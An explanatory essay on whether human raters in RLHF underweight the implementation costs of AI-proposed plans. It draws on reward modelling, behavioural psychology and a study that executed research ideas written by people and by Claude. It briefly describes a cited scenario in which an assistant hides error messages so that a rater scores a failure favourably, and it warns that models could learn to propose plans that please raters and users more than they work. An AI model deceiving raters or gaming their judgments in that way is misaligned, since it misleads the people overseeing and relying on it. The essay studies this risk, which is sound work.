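# Do human raters underweight the implementation costs of AI-proposed plans?

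## The question, and how ratings become rewards

AI developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their outputs. The raters may be paid annotators, expert reviewers or ordinary users, and the outputs now include plans, research proposals and code that nobody has yet tried. To rate these well, people have to predict the implementation cost, which is the effort, money, maintenance and risk involved in carrying out a proposal and keeping it running. If raters give that cost too little weight, models trained on their ratings may learn to propose plans that look better to raters than they turn out to be in practice.

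Suppose a food bank keeps running out of staples and asks an AI model what to do. One answer proposes a forecasting system that collects delivery data from six suppliers and predicts demand for each item. It would save the staff ten hours a week, but they would spend seven hours a week repairing it when suppliers change their file formats. The other answer proposes a shared spreadsheet with a reorder level for each item, which would save five hours a week and take one hour to maintain. The spreadsheet is the better plan, because it saves a net four hours a week and the forecasting system saves three. A rater might still choose the forecasting system. They may have read about the upkeep and given it too little weight. They may never have thought of it, if the answer doesn't mention it. Or they may have no general tendency to underweight upkeep, and this happens to be the proposal, out of several,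 that they misjudged in its favour.

### From a rating to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such choices to train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers begin with a model that can only continue a text, and train it on good examples of questions and answers until it responds to requests. The model then writes two or more outputs for the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Two outputs and the rater's choice between them form a preference pair. The developers use a large collection of these pairs to train a reward model to predict what raters would choose. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with an extra layer that converts a whole answer into one number. In the last stage, the original model answers new prompts,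 the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much during this stage.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two outputs, then, in the form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives,

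P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one output to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

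A preference pair contains very little information about why the rater chose one response over the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons may hide how strong a preference was. According to Lambert, even when annotators give graded ratings, the most common practice is to keep only the direction of the preference. If two raters choose the same plan, their records are the same even if one hesitated over its seven hours of weekly upkeep and the other never noticed them.

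In practice, developers keep collecting preferences and retraining the reward model. They also use AI judges alongside people, which scales well but can pass on the judges' biases. For mathematics and much of coding, they also use rewards that a program can verify. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a food bank will still be able to run that code in two years, so training still has to rely on someone's judgment of such questions instead of the outcome. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and a plan's implementation costs are one area where the proxy could differ from the real objective.

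### What a plan costs and what a rater perceives

Implementation cost consists of execution, maintenance and risk. Execution is the work of getting the plan running, such as writing the forecasting code and persuading six suppliers to share their data. Maintenance is the weekly repair work afterwards. Risk is the expected cost of fixing what goes wrong. A one-in-ten chance each year of a failure that takes a hundred hours to clean up adds ten hours to each year's expected cost, even in years when nothing fails.

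Any of these costs can be visible or hidden. A visible cost is one a reader can find in the proposal itself, such as the number of steps or a stated budget. A hidden cost appears only in execution or later use. Maintenance costs are probably hidden more often than execution costs, but a careful proposal can state its upkeep, and a simple-looking step like "obtain supplier data" can conceal months of negotiation. Visibility also doesn't determine what a rater notices. Someone who has run a forecasting system can guess at repairs the text never mentions, and a tired annotator can skip a budget in the first paragraph.

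A simple formula keeps these things apart:

score = perceived benefit − λ × perceived cost

The weight λ (lambda) is 1 for a rater who counts an hour of cost as heavily as an hour of benefit, and 0 for one who ignores cost. Assume for now that the rater perceives the food bank's figures correctly, and let one hour a week be worth one point, an arbitrary scale. The forecasting system then scores 10 − 7λ and the spreadsheet 5 − λ. At λ = 1 the forecasting system trails by one point, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 27% chance that the rater chooses it. At λ = ½ it leads by two points, and the chance is 88%. It scores higher than the spreadsheet whenever λ is below five-sixths, so with these numbers fairly mild neglect of cost is enough to reverse the preference. Whatever the raters' λ, the reward model learns only from their choices.

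### Three explanations of an overrated plan

**Underweighting** means that the rater notices the cost but λ is below 1. Economists have estimated a similar weight for consumers. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2019) compares studies using a model in which a good has a posted price p and a less conspicuous extra charge τ, and the buyer behaves as if the total were p + mτ. Full attention is m = 1. The mean of m over eleven estimates is 0.44, but they range from zero for the shipping charge on iPods in eBay auctions to 0.82 for the shipping charge on some CDs. The closest example to upkeep in that collection is the fuel a car uses after purchase. One study estimated that buyers give fuel costs 0.76 times the weight of the sticker price, and another could not reject equal weight. People can evidently neglect running costs, though the car studies don't show that they always do. There seems to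 be no comparable estimate for people who rate AI outputs.

**Cost not perceived** is a different failure, in which the rater gives the cost its full weight but underestimates it. For example, a rater with λ = 1 who thinks both of the food bank's plans need half their true upkeep would score them 6.5 and 4.5, exactly as a fully informed rater with λ = ½ would. More ratings of the same two plans won't distinguish the two raters, so someone has to ask them what they thought the upkeep was.

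*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the unseen part and scores the outcome they believe in, so RLHF rewards whatever looks good under that belief. In the running example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. If the rater reads a clean log optimistically, a hidden failure scores higher than a reported one. Missing information causes this problem only when the rater guesses too favourably. For an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the assistant behaves, the gap between apparent and true value disappears on average, even if they see very little. The result concerns idealised raters and events concealed during a task, so it applies to later upkeep only by analogy. The analogy is close, because a rater who assumes that any system with six data feeds will need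 a day of repairs a week is not fooled by a proposal that leaves those repairs out.

**The selection effect** can inflate the top plan's score even when raters have no bias about costs or anything else. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose an AI model drafts ten equally good plans, and a rater scores them with independent, unbiased, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-rated plan will be the one with the most favourable error, and its score will exceed its true value by 1.54 points on average. The average excess is 0.85 points with three plans and 0.56 with two.

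Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best plan. That plan's score is right on average, and its true value is at least as high as the winner's. So on average the winner's score cannot be lower than its true value, and with any real noise it will usually be higher.

Suppose half of the variance in the rater's errors comes from misjudged benefits and half from misjudged costs, independently. Then half of the 1.54 points, or 0.77, will come from costs that are higher than the rater expected. An auditor who followed up the winning plans would find overruns in most of them and could easily conclude that raters neglect cost, even though λ was 1 and the cost estimates across all ten plans were right on average.

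The ten-plan figure is probably towards the high end. When the plans really differ in quality, the top-rated plan is more often the best one, so the expected disappointment is smaller. For three plans spaced one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for this case. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) traced the error to their simulation and concluded that the effect fades more slowly than they had reported.) Errors that the estimates share also reduce the disappointment. A rater who misjudges what an hour of staff time is worth will misjudge it for every plan, and ten drafts from one model probably have a lot in common. However, complicated plans may be harder to judge than simple ones, which would make their scores scatter more widely and put more of them at the top by luck.

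The effect can also be large in practice. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026). Specialists overlook the effect too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two relied on an evaluation method prone to this kind of optimism.

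The three explanations also have different consequences. If ten plans are equally good, choosing the top-rated one does no harm except that people expect too much of it. But raters who underweight or fail to notice costs pick the worse plan, and they repeatedly err in the same direction. The explanations can combine. When raters miss more of the cost in some plans than in others, choosing the highest score favours the plan with the most missed cost.

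### Evidence that would tell them apart

A supermarket experiment shows how to separate a cost that people don't know about from one that they know about and disregard. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, ran it at a Californian store where shelf prices left out a 7.375% sales tax. For three weeks in 2006 they added tags with the tax-inclusive price to about 750 products, and sales of those products fell by about 8% relative to comparison goods. A price rise of the same size as the tax would have had nearly the same effect, so most shoppers had apparently been leaving the tax out of their decisions. The researchers also surveyed 91 customers at the door, and the median customer correctly said whether the tax applied for seven out of eight products, so shoppers were disregarding a tax they knew about.

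The survey was needed as well as the tags. Gabaix points out that ignorance in a survey is good evidence of inattention, whereas a correct answer does not show that the person takes the fact into account when choosing. For raters of AI proposals, the corresponding checks would give different results under each explanation:

| Check | Underweighting | Cost not perceived | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
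| Ask raters to estimate each plan's cost | Right on average | Too low on average | Right over all plans, too low for the winners |
| Tell raters the true cost and ask again | Little change, unless the reminder itself raises λ | Scores fall by the missing cost | Winners fall, the average stays put |
| Carry out a random sample of plans, including low-rated ones | Costly plans overrated | Plans with hidden costs overrated | No overrating on average |
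| Have a second rater score the winner independently | Score stays high if raters share the bias | Score stays high if raters share the blind spot | Score tends to fall back |

Following up a random sample of plans is expensive but probably the most informative check, because a study that follows up only the plans people adopted is subject to the selection effect.

None of these checks determines what λ should be for a cost that may never arise. If the food bank wants to convert one box of old paper records, a throwaway script that nobody could maintain is fine, and a reviewer who marks it down for its tangled structure is penalizing it for maintenance that will not happen. Neglecting a small cost can also be reasonable when noticing it takes effort. Chetty and colleagues calculate that a consumer who spends $1,000 on a good and ignores a 10% tax on it may lose only about $5, because the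 amount they buy is still close to the best one. A fair test of raters therefore needs to include costs large enough to change which plan is better and tell raters how long the result will stay in use, since they often cannot know this from the request alone.

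## What psychology predicts about rating a plan in advance

Nobody seems to have run anything like the supermarket experiment on people who rate AI proposals. But psychologists have spent decades studying how people judge options before seeing the consequences, and several well-known findings suggest that raters will give costs too little weight. Most of these experiments asked students about technologies, purchases, coursework or careers. People who rate AI-written plans usually won't have to carry them out, which matters a lot for some of the findings and hardly at all for others.

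### Attractive plans look cheap

People often judge the separate qualities of a thing from their overall feeling about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. People who like a technology tend to think it more useful and less dangerous than people who dislike it do. In reality, benefits and risks probably rise together, because societies rarely tolerate activities that are both dangerous and useless.

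In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the idea by telling people about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. More than 200 American undergraduates rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text on each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. One group read that nuclear power has a good safety record. Their average risk rating for it fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. Students who read about high benefits also rated the risks of all three technologies lower, on average, than they had before.

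Individual answers were much less regular than these averages. The texts moved the intended rating in only half of the 657 attempts. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The average result held up when *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship. However, stressing a technology's low benefits did not change its perceived risk. This exception hardly matters for AI proposals, which seldom emphasize low benefits.

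This finding probably carries over to raters better than any other in this literature. The students were judging technologies for society as a whole and would never have to run a nuclear plant, so they were in roughly a rater's position. The effect might be weaker for plans, because a plan gives a rater much more information than the words "natural gas", and someone who has just read a maintenance estimate has less need to rely on a feeling.

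A small effect could still matter. Suppose a rater gives the food bank's upkeep its full weight but expects 12 minutes less upkeep for every hour of savings a plan promises. The forecasting system, which saves ten hours, then seems to need five hours of upkeep instead of seven. The spreadsheet, which saves five hours, seems to need none instead of one. The two plans tie at five points, and with any stronger effect the worse plan wins. This rater underestimates the upkeep rather than underweighting it, and the error helps ambitious plans most.

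Finucane and colleagues also tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half of them a limit of 5.2 seconds per rating. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit averaged −0.45 for students with the time limit and −0.33 for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When the researchers compared students with one another on each item, the average correlation was −0.37 with the limit and −0.12 without it. Time pressure therefore seems to make people rely more on their overall feeling. But even without the limit, students took only about 5.5 seconds per rating on average, compared with 4.4 seconds with it, and it's unclear whether the finding applies to an annotator who has three minutes for a plan instead of ten.

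### People who advise and people who have to act

In 1998 Liberman and Trope proposed that people judge distant events mainly by how attractive the result is (desirability) and near events more by how easy it is to achieve (feasibility). In one of their experiments, students made a real choice among academic assignments that differed in interest and difficulty. They gave interest more weight relative to difficulty when choosing an assignment for the distant future than when choosing one for the near future.

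Those students would eventually have to do the work, but a rater normally won't. Construal-level theory, which grew out of this research, treats other people's decisions as a kind of distant event. It therefore predicts that a rater will neglect feasibility even in a plan that starts tomorrow.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (Danziger, Montal and Barkan, 2012), in which 115 students either chose a partner for a piece of coursework or recommended one to somebody else. One candidate usually finished on time but didn't always create a good atmosphere, and the other usually created a good atmosphere but didn't always finish on time. The second candidate was recommended by 76% of advisers but picked by 52% of choosers. Advisers also rated punctuality as less important than choosers did, at 6.90 against 7.42 out of 10.

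The gap appeared again when the choice was between seven years at medical school and a well-paid job. Of the advisers, 69% recommended medical school, while 43% of choosers picked it. Only 45% of advisers recommended it when they first did an unrelated exercise about how to stay healthy, which was meant to get them thinking about practical steps. In another experiment, 75% of advisers recommended it after imagining what they would advise, compared with 54% after imagining what they would choose for themselves. Advisers apparently don't put themselves in the other person's place unless someone asks them to.

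One result in this series helps separate the possible explanations for why raters overrate a plan. The researchers asked students for reasons for and against volunteering a few hours a week at a charity. Advisers listed about as many reasons against as choosers did (2.34 and 2.27 on average) but more reasons in favor (3.11 and 2.60), and they recommended volunteering more warmly. A rater like this could describe a plan's costs well but still underweight them, and so overrate the plan.

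These dilemmas only partly resemble a plan with a budget. A missed deadline is an implementation cost, but seven years of medical school involves personal ambition as well as cost. *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others*, a thesis, is closer because it treats price as a feasibility consideration. Across four studies, people gave price less weight, relative to qualities such as brand, when they predicted other people's preferences or chose for them. The effect was weaker when the other person was a friend, whereas annotators rate answers for strangers. Polman and Vohs (2016) describe the same tendency in people who urge a friend to go on a blind date. These people imagine how exciting the date could be, while people deciding for themselves imagine an awful evening with a boring partner.

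However, the theory behind all this did poorly in a large replication. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested its central claim, that distance makes people think more abstractly, on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, they found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. For social distance, the kind that separates a rater from a user, the effect was in the direction opposite to the one predicted, and it disappeared once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. They measured how abstractly people describe actions, not how much weight people give to feasibility, so the gap between advice and choice could still be real. But that gap has lost most of its theoretical support, and the remaining evidence for it comes from fairly small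 experiments, some of which only just reached statistical significance.

Advisers may also be more careful than choosers about risk. Dana and Cain reviewed the research on biased advice in *Advice versus choice* and concluded that advisers tend to be cautious when they have no money at stake. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, draw on a theory that could reconcile the two sets of results. People recommend bolder choices to others in areas where their culture admires boldness, such as romance, and the theory predicts that they recommend safer ones where it admires prudence, such as physical safety. If that is right, a rater might overlook seven hours of weekly repairs but still mark a plan down heavily because it could spoil a shipment of food. The weight λ would then differ between maintenance and risk.

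### Costs that are hard to judge, and costs that nobody mentions

A rater can read a number without knowing whether it is large. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) showed how this changes people's judgments by asking what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one or $20 for the larger one. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but as Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains, most people don't know how many entries a good dictionary has, so they give the number little weight until they have another to compare it with.

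Judging an option on its own can make people prefer less to more. Hsee (1998) found that, when people saw only one set of dinnerware, those shown 24 intact pieces valued them more highly than others valued a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. A 1999 review by Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and colleagues found such reversals in many studies.

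The effect depends on whether a person has a standard of comparison. It doesn't seem to depend on ownership, although these participants were imagining purchases for themselves. A rater who has never maintained a forecasting system has no such standard, so they can't tell whether seven hours of upkeep a week is normal or terrible. A preference pair solves this problem if both plans state their upkeep, because the rater can then compare seven hours with one hour. It helps much less if only one plan does, and a user who gives a single answer a thumbs-up has nothing to compare it with.

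Evaluability can also make raters overweight a cost. In the dictionary study, people who saw only one dictionary gave the torn cover too much weight relative to the number of entries. Similarly, a plan that includes the warning "this will break whenever a supplier changes its file format" looks defective, while a plan with the same weakness but no warning looks intact. So raters may underweight costs whose size they can't judge and overweight costs that look like defects, and training a model on their ratings could favor plans that don't mention the second kind.

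Some costs never come to mind. The opportunity cost of a choice is whatever the same money or time could have gone to instead. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked people to imagine that they could buy an appealing video for $14.99. When the alternative was simply not to buy it, 75% chose the video, compared with 55% when the alternative also mentioned keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. Everyone already knew that unspent money can buy other things, just as the supermarket's customers knew about the sales tax, but they apparently didn't think of it until they were reminded.

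Raters should overlook other uses of the money at least as much as buyers do, though nobody seems to have tested this. A buyer knows roughly what else they want, while a rater would have to guess what else a stranger could do with the money. If the food bank's staff spend seven hours a week repairing a forecasting system, they have seven fewer hours for sorting donations or driving the van, and neither answer mentions that. A preference pair doesn't help here as it does with upkeep, because both answers propose doing something and neither represents leaving the staff free for other work. On the other hand, if buyers forget other uses of their money because they want the video in front of them, raters may forget less, since the purchase doesn't tempt them.

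### Underestimating the work is mainly a doer's mistake

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when similar tasks have run late before. It could explain why raters would neglect costs, though the classic study gives a reason to doubt this. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date.

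The researchers then found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, while observers overestimated it. People predicting their own times mostly imagined the steps going as intended and paid little attention to how long such tasks had taken them before. Observers made more use of that history. An annotator is an observer, so this result suggests that annotators will estimate a plan's hours correctly or too high.

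A written plan may change this. The observers had some record of a real person to use, but someone rating an AI-written plan may know nothing about how the food bank's earlier projects went. The rater reads a scenario in which each step leads smoothly to the next, much like what the students imagined for themselves. The rater could also accept the schedule stated in the plan. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them.

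Unlike annotators, users who ask a model for a plan they intend to carry out, and rate it straight away, are predicting their own work. They have good reason to care how much work the plan involves, but they are also the people most likely to underestimate it. Their error would be in estimating the work rather than in caring too little about it, and a model trained on their ratings could learn that optimistic schedules please users.

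### People often prefer the feasible idea

Research on creativity points the other way. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2010), in *The Selection of Creative Ideas After Individual Idea Generation*, had people think up ideas alone and then select the best ones. Participants strongly tended to select feasible and desirable ideas at the expense of original ones. Those told to select creative ideas picked more original ones but were less satisfied with their choices.

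Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2012), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, told some participants that they might receive extra money in a lottery, to make them feel uncertain. These participants said they valued creativity as much as the other participants did, but in a reaction-time test they linked creativity, relative to practicality, more readily with unpleasant words. In a second experiment, people the researchers had nudged towards intolerance of uncertainty gave lower creativity ratings to a new running shoe that adjusted its fabric's thickness to cool the foot.

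The first study is evidence against the simple claim that λ is below 1 for everyone who judges an idea in advance, because it should have come out differently if people generally discounted feasibility. The running shoe result is weaker evidence here. Its raters had no part in making the shoe, much like annotators judging a plan, but they were rating creativity, and failing to notice that an idea is new is different from caring about its implementation costs.

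Neither study shows that people can spot hidden costs. The idea-selection research measures feasibility by judges' ratings, and nobody carries out the ideas to check. An idea can look feasible because it is familiar and short. The food bank's forecasting system, written up as five tidy steps, might look more feasible than a spreadsheet whose author lists everything staff will have to enter by hand. So people may care a good deal about how laborious a plan looks and still miss most of the labor, which would fit both these findings and those on evaluability.

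### How annotators reach a preference

Most of these experiments assume that people have a view about an option and that some bias distorts it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled view and form one when asked, based on whatever considerations stand out at the time, so the same person can give different answers on different occasions.

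The researchers looked for evidence in two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. PRISM records people's ratings of chatbot answers. When the same person had rated near-identical exchanges, about 20% of the pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Among pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

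For plans, this would mean that λ isn't a fixed trait of the rater. The same person might focus on the ten saved hours one day and the seven hours of repairs the next. That alone would make ratings inconsistent without biasing them overall. For raters to neglect costs, benefits would also have to be salient more often than costs. This is likely for most proposals, since their text is mainly about what they will achieve, but the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings can't confirm this assumption.

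The more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as less harmful than the other half did, by about 13 points on average. This could mean that careless raters are generally more lenient about risk, but part of the difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Their only comment on time pressure is that it encourages snap judgments, and the experiment with the 5.2-second clock is still better evidence on that point.

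A mouse-tracking study shows more directly what annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people online to compare pairs of chatbot answers. The text was blurred until annotators moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words each person read and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

Annotators rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on. On average they skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. The texts were roughly 135 words long, and the researchers had excluded the longest ones in the collection. A research proposal or migration plan can run to thousands of words, and if its risks and running costs come in a closing section, raters are likely to read that section least closely.

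The re-reading results are harder to interpret. Annotators re-read some part of the text in 54% of trials, the answer they eventually chose in 38%, and the one they rejected in 25%. Re-reading the plan they favor gives them a second chance to notice its costs, which should protect against neglect. But de Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators return to their favorite to confirm its quality, and someone looking for confirmation may skip over the maintenance estimate.

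Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, but the share of words annotators read made no detectable difference to agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. This is weak reassurance about costs, because three annotators who all skip the paragraph about upkeep can agree completely and still be wrong about what a plan costs.

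### Predictions for raters of AI plans

These findings suggest that raters will react strongly to costs that look bad at a glance, such as a long list of steps or an admitted defect, and too weakly to maintenance and opportunity costs. One test would compare two versions of a plan that take the same total hours of work, one with many small setup steps and the other with upkeep spread over the following year. Raters should prefer the version with upkeep. If they rate both the same, most of the argument from evaluability fails.

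Raters should also be more willing to choose a plan when the sentence about seven hours of weekly repairs comes at the end of the answer instead of the start, especially if the answer is long. Since the content is identical, only attention could explain the difference. Stating the upkeep of both plans should help inexperienced raters most, because people who have maintained similar systems already know how burdensome seven hours of weekly repairs is and should react to it even when they see one plan alone.

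If annotators and users both estimate how long a plan would take the user and then rate it, users should give lower estimates, because people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take (the planning fallacy). Annotators should give higher estimates but still rate laborious plans more favorably than users do, because they won't have to do the work. Missing information would be unlikely to explain that combination, so it would be good evidence of underweighting.

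Tighter time limits should strengthen the negative correlation between raters' estimates of benefit and cost, so that the plans they find most useful also seem the least costly to run. Researchers could test this by varying the time allowed per comparison and asking for both estimates afterwards. The effect should be largest for plans whose true benefits and costs are both high, because a favorable overall impression misleads raters most about the cost of those plans.

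## Research proposals scored before and after execution

People seldom carry out proposals that reviewers have already scored, so predictions about how raters treat costs are hard to test. Researchers at Stanford University had this done for 43 research ideas, some written by experts and some by an AI model. Reviewers scored each written idea, another researcher spent about a hundred hours carrying it out, and new reviewers scored the finished work.

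### What reviewers thought of the ideas on paper

The project began with *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which compared research ideas from people and a model. The researchers paid 49 experts in natural language processing to write one idea each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in mid-2024, wrote ideas on the same topics, using the same instructions and template. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing what it is asked. The researchers chose this field because such projects need little computing power or time.

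A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. The experts spent an average of 32 minutes on each review and gave scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality.

The experts' ideas averaged 6.53 for feasibility. The AI ideas that Claude ranked highest averaged 6.30, and a second set that Si picked by hand from Claude's output averaged 6.41. These differences could easily be due to chance, so reviewers thought the AI ideas were about as easy to carry out as the human ones. They found the AI ideas significantly more novel (5.62 and 5.78, against 4.86 for the experts' ideas).

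Some reviewers noticed when a proposal would take a lot of resources. One objected that a proposal involved retraining BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which would need many processors and cause delays. Others noted that proposals would require collecting datasets or running lengthy evaluations with native speakers. Si and colleagues list excessive resource demands among the common failings of the AI ideas, although they had told the model to consider feasibility.

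Feasibility was almost uncorrelated with the overall score (0.097), compared with correlations of 0.642 for expected effectiveness, 0.725 for novelty and 0.854 for excitement. The more feasible ideas were slightly less novel, which hides part of the relationship. Holding novelty constant raises feasibility's correlation with the overall score to about 0.22, which is still weak.

This is the closest the Stanford work comes to measuring λ, the weight a rater gives to cost, and at face value it suggests that λ is low. But the researchers had asked for ideas that someone could carry out in a few months, so the differences in feasibility may have been too small to affect the scores much. They also modeled the review form on those of academic conferences, where reviewers judge whether a paper deserves publication, not what it cost to produce. A reviewer who did that correctly would give the cost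 of the experiments hardly any weight, but might judge the ideas quite differently if asked which one a small lab should try next. A model trained on these overall scores would give feasibility little weight, whether or not the reviewers had made a mistake.

### A hundred hours on each idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 66 researchers for the second stage, to carry out ideas from the first stage. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without learning where it came from. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Si and colleagues paid them $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and reimbursed all computing costs.

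Forty-three of them finished, 19 working from human ideas and 24 from AI ideas. A new group of 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project. At these rates the pay alone came to about $120,000, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

The table gives the average scores of the same 43 ideas before and after execution.

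| Score (1–10) | Human ideas before | After | Change | AI ideas before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterward, and their scores fell significantly more on each. Si and colleagues call this the ideation-execution gap. The typical AI idea scored between 3 and 5 for effectiveness on the second review form, where 3 means the method was mostly no better than existing ones and 5 means mixed results. Neither group did well overall, since a 4 on the overall scale still means rejection by a major conference.

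The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell after execution is much stronger than the evidence that the human ideas finished ahead. The human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if all 181 reviews are treated as independent. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once. The fall is easier to detect because it compares each idea with its own earlier score, which removes much of the variation in quality between ideas.

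An idea's score before execution also barely predicted its score afterward. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that most excited reviewers at first tended to score lower after execution, although with only 24 ideas the true correlation could easily be zero. Noise in the first scores probably explains much of this. When Si and colleagues used half of the first-stage reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with them only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

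### The costs that reviewers missed

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by topic to see what had changed between the two stages. After execution, reviewers wrote about missing comparisons, weak experiments, poor generalizability and high resource requirements, which reviewers of the ideas alone had "almost entirely overlooked". One reviewer called Adaptive Contextual Pruning, an AI idea for keeping long answers relevant and concise, "very computationally expensive". That project still averaged 5.0 overall, well above the AI ideas' average of 3.41, so the heavy computation can't have lowered its score much.

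It seems odd that the first reviewers overlooked resources, since their form asked for a feasibility score and a reason for it. They may have judged feasibility by whether someone could run the experiments. The complaint about Adaptive Contextual Pruning seems to concern the resources needed to use the method, which would matter to everyone who adopted it and are much harder to see in a proposal.

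The AI ideas often proposed recruiting experts or native speakers to judge large numbers of model outputs. In six of the 24 AI projects, and in none of the 19 human ones, the researcher carrying out the idea replaced these judges with automatic evaluation to save time and money. If the source of an idea made no difference, all six replacements would fall in the AI group only about 2% of the time. People were apparently better than Claude at designing experiments that could be completed in three months.

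One of the six, Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, shows how an expensive step can raise a proposal's score. The plan was to have native speakers of several languages and cultural experts rate the model's outputs. A first-stage reviewer wrote that this analysis "could be a major contribution of this work", and Si and colleagues consider it one of the main reasons for the idea's high excitement score. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a second-stage reviewer complained that, without human evaluation, it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved.

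Anyone reading the proposal could see that it needed native speakers of several languages. The first reviewer seems to have considered what the evaluation would contribute but not what it would take to run, which makes this the best example of underweighting in the study. The example isn't conclusive, because the reviewer may have lowered the idea's feasibility score, which would hardly have affected the overall score.

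The six ideas that lost their expensive evaluations do not explain the gap, because their scores fell slightly less than those of the other AI ideas. When Si and colleagues exclude the six, the remaining ideas fall by 1.92 points on effectiveness and 2.01 overall, which implies that the six fell by about 1.75 and 1.88. On excitement, the six fell by about 1.5 points and the others by 1.84.

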